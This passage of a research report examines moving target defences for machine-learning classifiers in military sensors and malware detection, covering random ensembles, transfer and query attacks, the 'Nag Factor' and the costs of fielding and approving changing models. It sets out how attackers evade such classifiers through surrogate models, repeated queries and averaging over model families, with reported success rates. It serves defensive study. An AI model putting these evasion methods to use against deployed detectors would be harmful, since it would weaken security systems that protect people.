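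Dbouk and Shanbhag used the theory to design a new training method, BARRE. They claim that its random ensembles are about as robust as adversarial training or a conventional robust ensemble, with a fraction of the computation. A random ensemble runs only one randomly chosen model on each input, instead of all of them. This may be a good reason to use one on a small drone, but the benefit is in power and processing time, not secrecy.

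Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, extended the condition to any number of models. For each input they compare two quantities: the share of models that an attacker could fool one by one, and the largest share that a single perturbation fools together. They call the difference the matching penny gap, after a game in which a predictable player loses. The error rate of a random choice is then

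average error rate of the models − average matching penny gap

Suppose an attacker can fool four of five equally likely models separately, but at most three with the same perturbation. The random system is then wrong on that input 60% of the time instead of 80%, a gap of 20 percentage points. The system outperforms its best model only if the average gap across inputs is larger than that model's advantage over the average of the five.

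### A fixed rule that does as well

Even where picking a model at random works better than using any single model in the set, a fixed way of combining the models may work better than both. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that in two-class problems, such as classifying a target as "friendly" or "hostile", some fixed rule is always at least as robust as the random choice.

The rule weights each model's vote by its probability of being drawn and outputs "hostile" if the "hostile" votes make up more than a share α of the total weight. Each value of α gives a different fixed classifier. The proof shows that the random system's error rate under attack equals the average error rate of these classifiers as α runs from 0 to 1. At least one of them must be no worse than the average, so the defender can use that one.

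Suppose an attacker can make either model A or model C label a hostile input "friendly", but not both. Picking one of the two models at random gives the right answer half the time. A fixed rule that classifies an input as hostile whenever at least one model does is right every time. On friendly inputs, however, the attacker needs to fool only one model to make the rule raise a false alarm. If hostile and friendly inputs are equally common and equally vulnerable, the rule and the random draw both average 50%. If 70% of the vulnerable inputs are hostile, the rule is right on 70% of vulnerable inputs and the random draw is still right on 50%.

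The fixed rule has to run every model, so it no longer saves computation. But it makes the system easier to audit, because the same input always gets the same label. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives that as one reason to remove randomness from classifiers that add noise to their inputs. Its method draws the random values once, in advance, and reuses them. With enough draws, the fixed classifier very probably performs about as well under attack as the random one.

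### More than two classes

The two-class proof doesn't carry over to problems with more than two classes. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five points in a ring, each from a different class. These could be five radio signals, each with a different modulation. Any two neighbouring signals are close enough that an attacker can turn both into the same in-between signal.

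A fixed classifier has to give each in-between signal one label, so that label is wrong for one of the two neighbours. A signal is safe only if the in-between signals on both sides get its label, which is possible for at most two of the five. The error rate under attack is therefore at least 3/5. A random classifier can pick either neighbour's label with equal probability, so it is right half the time for every signal and its error rate is 1/2, lower than any fixed classifier can achieve.

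The benefit of choosing a classifier at random can be much larger. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues describe a data layout in which an attacker can make examples from any two classes identical, but never examples from three. A fixed classifier can protect only one class in this layout, while a random one is right at least half the time on every class. With 24 classes, as many as the modulations in RML2018.01A, accuracy under attack would be 4% for the fixed classifier and at least 50% for the random one. This layout requires a limit on the total size of the perturbation, like the power limit in radio, and cannot occur when the limit applies to each feature separately. Other layouts produce nearly the same benefit under either kind of limit.

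These examples are constructed, and the paper leaves more general kinds of data to future work. It also proves that checking whether the benefit reaches a given size is computationally intractable in general. The random classifier in these proofs has ideal odds at every in-between point, which a few trained networks are unlikely to reproduce. So random defences could in theory help modulation classifiers, but the theory gives no reason to expect that an existing ensemble achieves this benefit.

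Some recent defences report good results. In *DRIFT* (2025), short for "Divergent Response in Filtered Transformations", the defended network kept 60.2% robust accuracy under PGD with averaged gradients, and two other network designs kept more than 50%. An older defence based on random transformations fell below 10% on those two. The perturbation limit was 4/255, half the usual value for small photographs. A larger concern is that filters designed to respond differently may also have different gradients, and averaging those can miss a working attack. An attack that handled the filters one at a time, as ARC does with models, would be a better test.

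### Knowing the method but not the current state

Cryptographers assume that the opponent knows the method but not the key. Moving target defences for learned models differ in what they keep secret, and these differences matter a great deal when the attacker knows the design.

In MTDeep, the secret is which of a few known models will classify the input. *Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019), a version of Song and colleagues' paper, calls this a "weak form of MTD". The results on random ensembles apply to it, so the protection is only as large as the matching penny gap. Those results describe average accuracy over single attempts, and Lucas and colleagues showed that an attacker who can submit the same input repeatedly does better.

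fMTD and Morphence keep the parameters secret as well. An attacker who makes private models by the same procedure can average over those:

maximise the average of L(θ, x + δ, y) over models θ made by the defender's own procedure

This attack is EOT applied to freshly made models instead of rotated images. The attacker never learns the parameters in use, but only needs a perturbation that works on most models of that kind. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues' formula also covers this case, because it allows for any distribution of models, including those a defender makes by adding noise to parameters. A proper test would prepare the attack on one batch of new models and measure its success on another.

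Each extra bit of randomness in a memory address doubles the attacker's work, but the same isn't true of learned models, because a perturbation doesn't have to match one set of parameters exactly. Nearly four fifths of Amich and colleagues' adversarial photographs still worked after the models changed. An attacker with examples like these needs one or two attempts, even if the defender's generator has a 128-bit seed and could produce up to 2^128 different networks. Entropy, which Hobson and colleagues use to measure unpredictability, can therefore be very high even when the protection is small.

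*Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness* (2018) argues, more optimistically, that drawing from a large collection of networks makes perfect knowledge of the target impossible, and that this is enough to defeat an attacker whose perturbations are limited in size. The first claim is reasonable, but an attacker with a transferable example doesn't need perfect knowledge.

Secrecy has some value in theory. Pinot and colleagues showed that in their game an attack designed to work against any unknown classifier is always less effective than one tailored to a known classifier, but their theorem doesn't quantify the difference. Song and colleagues found a large difference, but with perturbations so small that a defender can't count on attackers keeping to them.

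Renewal is most useful after a leak. An opponent who recovers a device has its exact parameters and can attack that model directly, without averaging over possible models. Once the other devices have changed their parameters, the opponent knows only the method and a model of the same general kind. An attack built on the recovered model then has to transfer to the new ones, and the defender's gain depends on how much the differences between the models hinder that transfer.

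Movement works only if the opponent can't calculate the next state. Indu Manickam, who worked on the aircraft address tests at Sandia National Laboratories, points out that software produces only pseudorandom numbers, which follow a hidden pattern. Even if outsiders can't detect the pattern, a captured device may contain the seed that produces it. If that seed is the only source of randomness for the device's later models, an opponent who also knows the procedure and has the training data can make the same models.

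## Does movement stop an attacker who can only observe and query?

Movement slows some of these attackers, but in the most direct test so far it seldom stopped them. They can still use surrogate models and query attacks, and if the defence is random, they can also resubmit the same input in the hope that a later random choice favours them. How much movement helps depends on how much the models differ in which inputs fool them, how much each attempt demands of the attacker, and how many wrong answers the attacker needs.

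### Four moving defences in malware detection

*Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (Rashid and Such, 2023) compares DeepMTD, Morphence, MTDeep and StratDef. Rashid and Such designed StratDef, so they were partly testing their own work. DeepMTD and Morphence make new models from a base model, while MTDeep and StratDef choose among a fixed set of models. The figures below come from the paper's 2025 revision.

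They also tested three defences that do not move: a single adversarially trained network and two voting systems that used the same models as StratDef. In majority voting, most of the models had to agree, while in veto voting a single "malware" vote was enough to block a program.

DREBIN and AndroZoo are datasets of Android apps, and SLEIPNIR is a dataset of Windows programs. They represent each program as a list of 10,000 to 58,975 yes-or-no features, such as whether it asks for a certain permission. The attacker had to make malware look harmless without breaking it. To keep it working, the attacker could add some features and remove others on the Android datasets, but could only add features on SLEIPNIR. Rashid and Such changed the feature lists without rebuilding the programs, so a real attacker would have more work to do.

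The black-box attacker saw only the detector's labels and knew roughly what kind of features it used. The grey-box attacker also had the training data, but not the models or their settings. Neither knew that the target was a moving defence, although Rashid and Such designed their attacks with that possibility in mind.

### Attacks that transfer

The black-box attacker submitted about 1,400 to 1,500 ordinary programs to the detector, recorded its answers and used them to train four surrogate models of different kinds. The attacker then prepared adversarial examples on the surrogates and sent the detector only those that fooled at least three.

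Against the weakest defence on each dataset, this attack evaded detection with 96.3% of examples on DREBIN, 42.3% on SLEIPNIR and 96.1% on AndroZoo. The average evasion rates across all the transfer attacks, including older ones with less varied surrogates, were 56%, 12.9% and 50.3%. These rates exclude malware for which the attacker found no example that fooled the surrogates, so they overstate the share of all malware that would evade detection.

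On the Android datasets, the attacker achieved an evasion rate of about 40% using surrogates trained on as few as two samples. Two answers reveal almost nothing about a particular detector, so many of the examples probably exploited weaknesses that most such detectors share. Morphence replaces its models after 1,000 queries. It did so while the attacker was still collecting answers, but this did not prevent evasion on the Android datasets.

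Some defences stopped nearly all of the examples. StratDef let through fewer than 1% of them on AndroZoo. On SLEIPNIR, Morphence let through about 1% on average and veto voting let through 0%, though both raised more false alarms than most of the other defences.

Comparing StratDef with the voting systems helps separate the effect of movement from the effect of having different models. When the attacker had the training data for SLEIPNIR, no example evaded StratDef, and fewer than ten evaded majority voting, which used the same models but never moved. Most of the protection in that test must have come from the variety of the models.

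Against the defences that varied their answers most, surrogates trained on the detector's answers often worked better than surrogates trained on its training data. An opponent who has similar footage but cannot query the detector may therefore be at a disadvantage.

### Attacks that use queries

In the query attacks, the attacker kept adding features of harmless programs to a malware sample and checked the label after each change. The black-box attacker chose the changes at random, while the grey-box attacker started with the features most common in harmless programs. The table shows average evasion rates across all seven defences, with the highest rate in brackets.

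| Attack | DREBIN | SLEIPNIR | AndroZoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box queries | 72% (99%) | 69% (91%) | 90.3% (100%) |
| Grey-box queries | 84.6% (99%) | 91% (94%) | 79.6% (100%) |

Query attacks succeeded in several cases where transfer attacks had failed. StratDef had stopped almost every transferred example on AndroZoo, but the black-box query attack had an average success rate of 90.3% across seven defences. Its success rate against StratDef must therefore have been at least 32%, even if it always succeeded against the other six. The black-box attacker defeated most defences within 100 queries on the Android datasets and 150 on SLEIPNIR.

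On DREBIN, only about 20% of black-box query attacks succeeded against StratDef, while majority voting with the same models gave minimal protection. StratDef may have done better because it relies on its strongest models, whereas a majority vote gives weak models equal weight, and not because it moves. Rashid and Such resubmitted each successful example 100 times, and the DREBIN examples that had evaded StratDef worked every time. If success had depended on which model was drawn, some should have failed on a repeat.

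Repeating the transferred examples gave similar results. An example that had once evaded DeepMTD, Morphence or MTDeep evaded it on all 100 repeats. Against StratDef, an average of 95% of repeats succeeded on DREBIN, 65.4% on AndroZoo and 53% on SLEIPNIR.

### Finding out how a defence moves

An attacker can submit the same samples many times and see whether the answers change. When Rashid and Such did this 100 times, MTDeep and DeepMTD nearly always gave the same answers. MTDeep's game had apparently settled on a single network. DeepMTD makes new models only when it is idle, so it may not have made any during the test. The poor results of these two defences therefore show how a moving defence performs when it does not move, and are weaker evidence about movement itself.

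Morphence gives the same answer to a repeated query until its query budget runs out. Rashid and Such submitted one sample 10,000 times. Its label changed after about 3,000 queries and changed back after about 5,000, then changed again after about 7,000 and changed back after about 8,000. All four changes fell on multiples of 1,000, which suggested that the models changed every 1,000 queries or more often, and the actual budget was 1,000.

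An attacker who knows the query budget can finish within it. Most of the query attacks needed fewer than 150 queries, well under the budget of 1,000. However, the budget counts everyone's queries, so it protects a busy service better than a quiet one. If the attacker sends one query in ten, each set of models answers only about 100 of the attacker's queries before the defender replaces it. An attacker could also use up the budget on purpose, so that the defender needs new models faster than the hardware can make them.

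Rashid and Such recommend that movement follow time or chance instead of users' behaviour, and that designers assume the settings will leak. They also advise defenders to check that a deployed system really moves, and to use models from different families, such as decision trees alongside neural networks. The number of models mattered less, since DeepMTD had 20 and was less robust than Morphence, which had four.

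Ryan, Kurlandski and Mathews (2026), in *Towards moving target defense for IoT malware detection*, distinguish "naive" defences, which cycle between unchanging models, from "full" ones, which refresh their models while running. They consider the full kind more effective. Rashid and Such's results don't support a simple ranking, because the naive StratDef resisted transfer better than the full DeepMTD. A newer design, *MTDroid* (2024), combines both ideas by repeatedly rebuilding a pool of varied models. Its designers report better robustness than earlier methods on three datasets.

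### What a retrained model gained in Gmail

A study of Google's email service measured how much protection a new model gives against an attacker who has the old one. Gmail uses a model called Magika to identify an attachment's file type so that it goes to the right malware scanner. Google had published the model, so attackers could prepare adversarial examples on an exact copy.

Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, found that changing ten bytes of a file made the published model misidentify it in 90% of cases. Examples made on one surrogate worked only 35% of the time against a model retrained with different random starting values and a different order of training data. But as the attacker trained more surrogates and looked for changes that fooled them all, the success rate approached that of an attack on the target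 itself.

Hiding which parts of the file the model reads had a similar result. An attacker with enough surrogates still succeeded more than 90% of the time. The attacker could also send test files and use the service's classifications to narrow down the hidden settings, which reduced the number of surrogates needed.

A secret key worked much better. Nasr and colleagues scrambled the model's input with one round of a standard cipher and trained the model on the scrambled data. An attacker who trained 512 surrogates with other keys had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Google has deployed this defence. It doesn't require regular key changes, though a defender who suspected a leak could train a new model with a new key.

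The scrambling protects mainly against attacks transferred from other models. Nasr and colleagues say an attacker can still get round it by searching with many queries, or by obtaining the key and the model. They also doubt it would suit harder tasks, where the patterns in the data are subtler. It may be a poor fit for radio and camera data, because noise causes small changes throughout the data and the cipher spreads each change across neighbouring values.

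### From malware to sensors

The closest military counterpart to these experiments is a malware or intrusion detector on a defence network, where an attacker can submit exact inputs and often find out whether they got through. Sensors differ from these detectors in ways that affect both transfer and query attacks.

Malware attacks need few queries partly because the features are yes-or-no values, so each change is large. Rashid and Such note that attacks on images, which make many small adjustments, may need far more. A receiver or camera also adds noise to every attempt and seldom returns a label the opponent can see. The figure of 100 to 150 queries is therefore probably much too low for attacks on a drone or radio receiver.

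Limits on what the attacker can change also matter. On average, transferred attacks evaded detection about a quarter as often on SLEIPNIR, where the attacker could only add features, as on the Android datasets. An opponent who can paint a vehicle but not change its shape is similarly restricted. A radio attacker has more freedom because a transmitter can produce almost any waveform within its power limit.

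Rashid and Such also applied fixed sets of changes to many malware samples, much as a radio attacker reuses a universal perturbation. These evaded the defences 20% of the time on DREBIN, 4.7% on SLEIPNIR and 3.3% on AndroZoo, far less often than changes tailored to each sample. If radio classifiers behaved the same way, movement would be more useful against jammers that cannot tailor each perturbation. But Rashid and Such did not test radio signals, and Sandler and colleagues' universal perturbations worked well against a fixed radio classifier.

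The importance of variety probably carries over better than any of the percentages, since Martin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with image recognition.

### The attacker who tries again

Random defences are weak against repeated attempts, a weakness that Lucas and colleagues call the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. The attacker submits the same input each time and needs only one wrong answer.

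Suppose a random classifier labels an attacked input correctly with probability p, and each draw is independent. The probability that it is right N times in a row is

p^N

If a classifier makes a new random choice on each try and is right 90% of the time, its chance of being right on all ten tries is 35%, compared with 90% if it chooses once and keeps that choice. Even if it is right 99% of the time, choosing again on each try leaves it only a 50% chance of being right on all 69 of 69 tries.

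The formula applies to one input at a time, and accuracy over many inputs need not fall to zero. If a defence is always right on 60 of 100 attacked inputs, always wrong on 20 and right half the time on the other 20, its accuracy on a single try is 70%. After ten tries on each input it is about 60%, because repetition helps the attacker only on the 20 uncertain inputs.

Lucas and colleagues tested the argument on randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the results into votes of different sizes. The system was always less robust to repeated attempts when it used fresh noise for every vote than when it reused the same noise, even with the 100 copies per vote that the defence's inventors used.

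They then tested whether randomness at least helps against a white-box attacker by comparing three random defences with fixed versions of them. With about five or more noisy copies per vote, fixed and random smoothing were equally robust under PGD. The two versions also gave nearly identical results for a defence that adds noise to an image and then moves it towards typical data.

The third defence, DiffPure, adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images. Its robust accuracy was 67% with one fixed noise pattern, 83% when it alternated between two, and 88% with unrestricted random noise. When it cycled through three patterns, it matched the random version.

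Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from removing the noise. That is fair, but changing the pattern cut the error rate from 33% to 12%, a sizeable benefit. Alternating between two patterns is also movement, though anyone who knows the system can predict it. The gain may partly reflect a weak attack, since an attacker who knew both patterns could average the gradient over them. Either way, unpredictability added little beyond a short, fixed rotation.

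Lucas and colleagues accept that randomness makes query attacks harder, but they recommend avoiding it where possible and testing a fixed version of any defence that uses it.

### What if each attempt is risky?

The Nag Factor assumes that attempts take few resources and carry little risk. That assumption is reasonable for spam or a public website, but an opponent who sends a vehicle past a sensor may lose the vehicle.

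Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and c the chance that a failed attempt ends the campaign, for example because the defender destroys the vehicle or recognises the trick. If the attacker otherwise keeps trying, the chance of eventual success is

s / (1 − (1 − s)(1 − c))

With s = 10% and no risk, the attacker is certain to succeed eventually. The chance of success falls to 36% if one failure in five ends the campaign, and to 18% if half of them do. It falls to 10%, the same as against a defence that made its random choice once, only if every failure ends the campaign. Risk reduces the Nag Factor, but it doesn't make fresh randomness an advantage for the defender.

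A single approach to the camera may also give the attacker many attempts. If the camera classifies ten frames a second and changes model with every frame, it draws ten models in one second, and the attacker takes no extra risk to face the last nine.

### Ten frames of one object

In a hypothetical example, a defender has five equally likely models, and an object is painted so that it always fools two of them. The camera takes ten frames. The defender can draw a new model independently for each frame, or draw one and use it for all ten.

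| What the attacker needs | New model for every frame | One model for the whole pass |
|---|---|---|
| At least one wrong frame | 99.4% | 40% |
| At least six wrong frames | 17% | 40% |
| Ten wrong frames | 0.01% | 40% |

The top value in the middle column is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, and the bottom value is 0.4¹⁰. Changing models with every frame helps an attacker who needs four errors or fewer, but hinders one who needs five or more.

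The number of errors an attacker needs depends on how the system uses the labels. If a single "hostile" frame raises an alarm, hiding a missile launcher requires all ten frames to be misclassified, which switching models makes almost impossible, but switching almost guarantees the one error needed to raise a false alarm over a decoy. With switching, a system that acts on the majority of frames would be wrong 17% of the time instead of 40%, not counting ties.

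Running all five models on every frame and taking a majority vote would work even better than switching in this example, because the object fools only two of them. But voting takes five times as much computation, and if the object fooled three models, the vote would fail on every frame, while switching would be wrong on 60% of frames on average.

The example also assumes that the attacker has found a pattern that fools only some of the models. The adversarial examples that evaded StratDef on DREBIN by transfer succeeded in 95% of repeated attempts on average. At that rate, if the draws are independent, the chance of ten successes in a row is at least 60%, so switching models would offer little protection even against an attacker who must succeed on every frame.

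### Slowing queries, or catching them

Randomness helps most against attackers who are still searching for an adversarial example, because noise can hide the effect of the small changes they try. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) reports that adding a little noise to each input disrupted most of the eight query attacks tested on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with little loss of accuracy. The defence needs one extra line of code and no new models.

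In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) showed that the protection depends on how large the defender's noise is relative to the changes the attacker makes while searching. An attacker can respond with larger changes, but these locate the nearby decision boundary less precisely. Adding more noise strengthens the defence but loses some accuracy. Qin and colleagues reduced that loss by training the model further on noisy inputs.

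A defence can mislead an attacker's search without being random. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* proposes a fixed distortion of confidence scores that never changes the top label. Because the label stays the same, the defence preserves accuracy but cannot hinder an attacker who uses only labels, as Rashid and Such's attackers did.

Defenders can also try to detect an attack from its queries. Most query attacks submit many near-copies of one input, so Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed storing past queries and flagging new ones that resemble them too closely. The defender can then reject the query or ban the account. One such system, Blacklight, cut the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based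 Black-Box Attacks* (2023).

These detectors have weaknesses. Chen, Carlini and Wagner themselves described a way to disguise the similarity between queries. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) reports that later attacks adjust the direction and size of their changes to stay below the detector's threshold. *Blacklight* (2020) reports that the 2019 detector caught only a small share of an attack's queries, which left it vulnerable to a persistent attacker with several accounts. A simple limit on queries per account is vulnerable to the same kind of attacker.

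Detection suits some military systems much better than others. A language model or malware scanner on a defence network has named users, and an administrator can investigate or block one of them. A camera has no user accounts, and its successive frames nearly always look alike. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives stills from a security camera as an example of harmless inputs that similarity detectors may flag. Detectors on radio receivers would probably have the same trouble with a beacon that repeats its signal. Attackers can already make fewer queries against such sensors, because each attempt is difficult to make and observe.

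A detector that looks for similar queries is also unlikely to notice Rashid and Such's transfer attack, because its queries were ordinary, varied programs. Detection and movement could therefore complement each other. Rashid and Such point out that a moving defence cannot detect an attack by itself, and suggest using a detector to trigger a change of models. They left testing this to later research.

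Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, regard random choice among models as a way to delay an attack, and advise defenders to prepare for recovery as well. In one of their examples, either of two features is enough to identify legitimate traffic. An attacker who has learned to imitate only one can get past a model that accepts either, but the defender can recover by switching to a model that requires the other. If the attacker has learned both, the defender needs new features and new data.

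Constant rotation makes this kind of recovery harder, because a patient attacker can collect answers from every model in use. If the defender keeps one model out of service until a detector raises the alarm, the attacker cannot query that model in advance. The reserve model still has to make different mistakes from the others, or the examples that fooled them will fool it too.

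## What would it take to field a moving model?

There appears to be no public record of a moving learned model in military service. Sandia's aircraft bus changes addresses, not models, and Martin and colleagues' defence for forward-deployed systems was a laboratory test. Civilian work is also scarce. Ryan and colleagues reviewed the literature in 2026 and found 122 papers of interest, only four of which describe systems that build and replace models while running. Three of those systems classify images and one detects Android malware. A classified military system may exist, but without public data from one, the practical demands have to be estimated from laboratory figures and simple arithmetic.

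### Carrying several models

Suppose a classifier takes up 50 megabytes, which is about 12.5 million parameters at four bytes each. Ten such models need 500 megabytes of storage, which is not much even for a small drone. Working memory is a tighter limit, because a processor can only run a model that it has loaded. If a device keeps one model loaded and reads the next from storage at 500 megabytes a second, each change takes 0.1 seconds. With a camera that takes ten frames a second, changing models every frame would leave no time to run them. The device must therefore hold all ten models in working memory or change models less often.

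Computing power is a limit mainly if all ten models vote on each input, and stopping early, as fMTD does, eases it.

Specialised chips may restrict the number of models further. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) describes a defence against side-channel attacks, which work out a model's parameters from physical traces such as a chip's power use. The defence stores several trained versions of a network on Google's Edge TPU, a low-power chip for running neural networks. The designer first finds out how many versions the chip's memory and response time allow, then calculates how much their parameters must differ and trains them to differ by that much with an acceptable loss of accuracy. To save resources, the designer can vary only the layers that are easiest to attack.

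This would be useful against an opponent who takes measurements from a captured chip, but different parameters don't guarantee resistance to adversarial examples.

### Making new models in the field

Building new models takes far more computation than running them. *MorphStrata* (2026) adapts Morphence's method to time series (measurements taken at successive moments). On one dataset, an ordinary model took 1.16 minutes to train, while a moving set of models took 9.6 minutes with adversarial training on FGSM examples and 41.6 minutes with BIM examples. Across all conditions tested, the moving defence took 5.81 to 91.13 times as long to train as the ordinary model, mostly because several copies needed adversarial training. If the same ratios held for a model that takes ten hours to train, a new set would take between 2.5 and 38 days on the same hardware.

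Ryan and colleagues recommend doing adversarial training only once, on the base model, so that new models inherit its robustness. This would save most of the training time, but the new models would probably also share more of the base model's weaknesses.

Power is another limit. Song and colleagues needed about 45 minutes to make 20 models on an embedded board. If such a board draws 30 watts, it uses 22.5 watt-hours in that time, a quarter of a 90 watt-hour drone battery. A drone would have to make its models while charging, whereas a vehicle with a running engine has more freedom over when to make them.

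Retraining also requires training data on the device. The data is bulky and hard to keep current, and an opponent who captures it can use it to train surrogates. Adding data collected in the field means training on labels nobody has checked. Ryan and colleagues make this criticism of MTDroid, which mixes incoming samples into its training data. An opponent could also plant samples in the incoming data to poison the next generation of models.

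Sardino, a later system from the developers of DeepMTD, avoids retraining altogether by using small networks that turn random numbers directly into the parameters of new classifiers. It makes these models in milliseconds and can replace up to 100 of them between one camera frame and the next. Each model classifies between 94.6% and 96.9% of traffic signs correctly. Ryan and colleagues consider this approach promising for small devices, which would need only an occasional new base model and no training data. But the generating networks stay fixed between updates, so an opponent who captures them can prepare an attack on the whole family of models.

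### Sending models over a weak link

The alternative is to build models at a base and send them out. Ten 50-megabyte models total 500 megabytes, or 4,000 megabits. Sending them over a 1-megabit-per-second link takes 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes. If 20 drones share the link and each needs its own set, delivery takes more than 22 hours.

The table compares this with smaller updates. The last column assumes that jamming leaves the link usable a tenth of the time. All the figures exclude error correction and other traffic.

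| What the base sends | Size | Time on a clear link | Time on a jammed link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten full models | 500 MB | 67 minutes | 11 hours |
| Ten models at one byte per parameter | 125 MB | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| One full model | 50 MB | 6.7 minutes | 67 minutes |
| The last layers of one model, 5% of its parameters | 2.5 MB | 20 seconds | 3.3 minutes |
| A 128-bit seed or key | 16 bytes | Under a millisecond | As soon as the link opens |

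Smaller updates have drawbacks. Storing parameters less precisely can reduce accuracy. If only the last layers change, an attacker can target the earlier ones, which stay the same. A seed is useful only to a device that has a generator like Sardino's or enough power to retrain.

A unit could also load encrypted models before it leaves. A hundred models, enough for a new one every day for more than three months, take up 5 gigabytes. The base would then broadcast a short key each day to unlock the next model. The unit can receive the key without breaking radio silence, and an opponent who captures the unit cannot read the models still locked. If jamming blocks the key, the unit keeps its current model and is no worse off than with a fixed defence. But the base cannot tell which units have received the key, so it has to repeat the broadcast.

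Sending the inputs to a central computer is less attractive. A 200-kilobyte image takes 1.6 seconds to send at 1 megabit per second, far too slow for a camera that takes ten images a second. Ryan and colleagues also question EI-MTD, which sends each image to a scheduler and then on to another device. If the image has to be sent anyway, the whole classifier could run centrally, where there is room for larger and more robust models. They suggest keeping a small moving model on the device for a first check and sending only suspicious cases to the central computer.

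### Keeping the seed secret

A device that makes its own models can keep a captured seed from revealing later seeds by mixing in fresh physical noise each time it renews the seed and erasing the old values. Each device also needs its own seed, or losing one device would expose the others.

The US Department of Defense's AI cybersecurity guide (DoD, 2025) covers some of this. It lists tamper resistance and cryptographic key management among the controls that developers should consider.

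Erasing old values makes accidents harder to investigate, because nobody can rebuild the model that made the mistake. The device could encrypt its records with a public key while headquarters keeps the private key, so that neither the device nor anyone who captures it can read them. Even with the right seed, retraining on different hardware may not reproduce exactly the same parameters, so the safest record is a copy of each model. At 50 megabytes a model, storing copies is practical if the model changes daily but not if it changes with every frame.

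### When cooperating units disagree

Two drones with different models may give the same vehicle different labels. If each is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, exactly one is wrong in 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of cases. With ten drones, at least one is wrong about 40% of the time. Real models share many errors, so they would disagree less often, but even occasional disagreements matter when one drone hands a target to another.

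Disagreement between drones can be a warning of an attack, but someone has to decide which drone to believe. Confidence scores make this harder, because a score of 0.8 from one model may be less reliable than the same score from another. The force would have to calibrate each model before combining their answers, and each report would need to identify which model produced it.

Units could avoid the problem by all switching to the same model at once, much as radios change channel together. But if one unit were captured, the whole force's model would be exposed until the next change. A compromise is to share a model within each small group of units that work closely together and use different models in different groups. The commander can then choose how much consistency to give up to limit the damage from a capture.

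### Approving a model that changes

Military testing normally establishes how a particular version of a system behaves under stated conditions. A moving defence may replace that version before its test results have been documented. The UK Ministry of Defence's policy *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) requires developers who update an AI system to test both its existing and its new behaviour, including by repeating earlier tests to check that the update hasn't broken anything (regression testing). Developers who intend a system to be modified also need procedures to keep its behaviour acceptable. The policy therefore allows a system to change if the developer provides evidence each time.

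Under the US guide, an AI model doesn't need its own authorisation to operate. Developers add evidence about the model to the security file of the system that hosts it. Adding a model to an approved system typically requires no new authorisation unless the risk changes, and the responsible official makes the final decision. Developers should still scan for vulnerabilities each time they add a model, and record its training background and test results.

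That would be manageable for a monthly change, but not for the faster designs. If Morphence replaces ten models every 1,000 queries and a camera sends it ten images a second, it uses 8,640 models a day. Sardino at its maximum would use 1,000 a second. A developer might argue that these aren't new models, since DoD describes a model as an algorithm and a dataset, and both stay the same. An official could accept that argument only with good evidence about the whole family of models the procedure can produce.

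Sampling can provide some of this evidence. If 300 models drawn at random from the family all pass a test, the tester can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the family would fail it. In a fleet of 200 drones with a model each, a failure rate just under 1% would still mean about two bad models on average, and sampling wouldn't show which drones had them.

The device can also test each new model before using it. Validating 100 of Sardino's models took 7.2 seconds, or 72 milliseconds each. Sardino skips this step because it would take too long between frames, but 72 milliseconds is negligible for a device that changes its model every hour. Testing therefore conflicts mainly with very fast movement, which is probably unnecessary against an opponent who gets only a few observations a day. However, a quick test on stored images checks only accuracy on ordinary inputs. A test with ten-step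 PGD takes at least ten times as long, and no onboard test can replace a flight trial.

A more cautious option is to approve a library of models in advance, for example 100, and let the device switch only among those. Every model then has a full test record. However, the set is finite, so an opponent who obtains the whole library can prepare for all of it.

Testers also need to check how much a system moves. Ryan and colleagues found that in one StratDef configuration, meant for a strong attacker and frequent attacks, one model had a 98.6% chance of answering and there was only one alternative. Such a system would be easy to approve because it is almost a fixed model, but it would offer little of the uncertainty its owner expected.

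Faults are harder to reproduce when the model varies. Suppose a drone picks one of 20 models at random and misidentifies a bus, and only one of the models makes that mistake. An investigator who replays the image with a randomly chosen model has a 5% chance of seeing the error, and needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the drone logged which model it used, one attempt is enough. The log also has to include the input and any random transformation applied to it.

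The Pentagon already requires similar records for software development. Under an instruction that took effect in September 2026, teams must record which AI models and versions they use to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Extending this to a targeting model in the field would follow the same principle but take more work.

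The people needed to oversee all this may be in short supply. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of them did not know whether their project would be continuously monitored after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's responsible AI office had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. The survey was small and some of the projects were at an early stage, but the Pentagon is poorly placed to monitor changing models if it already struggles with fixed ones.

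### What the rules ask for

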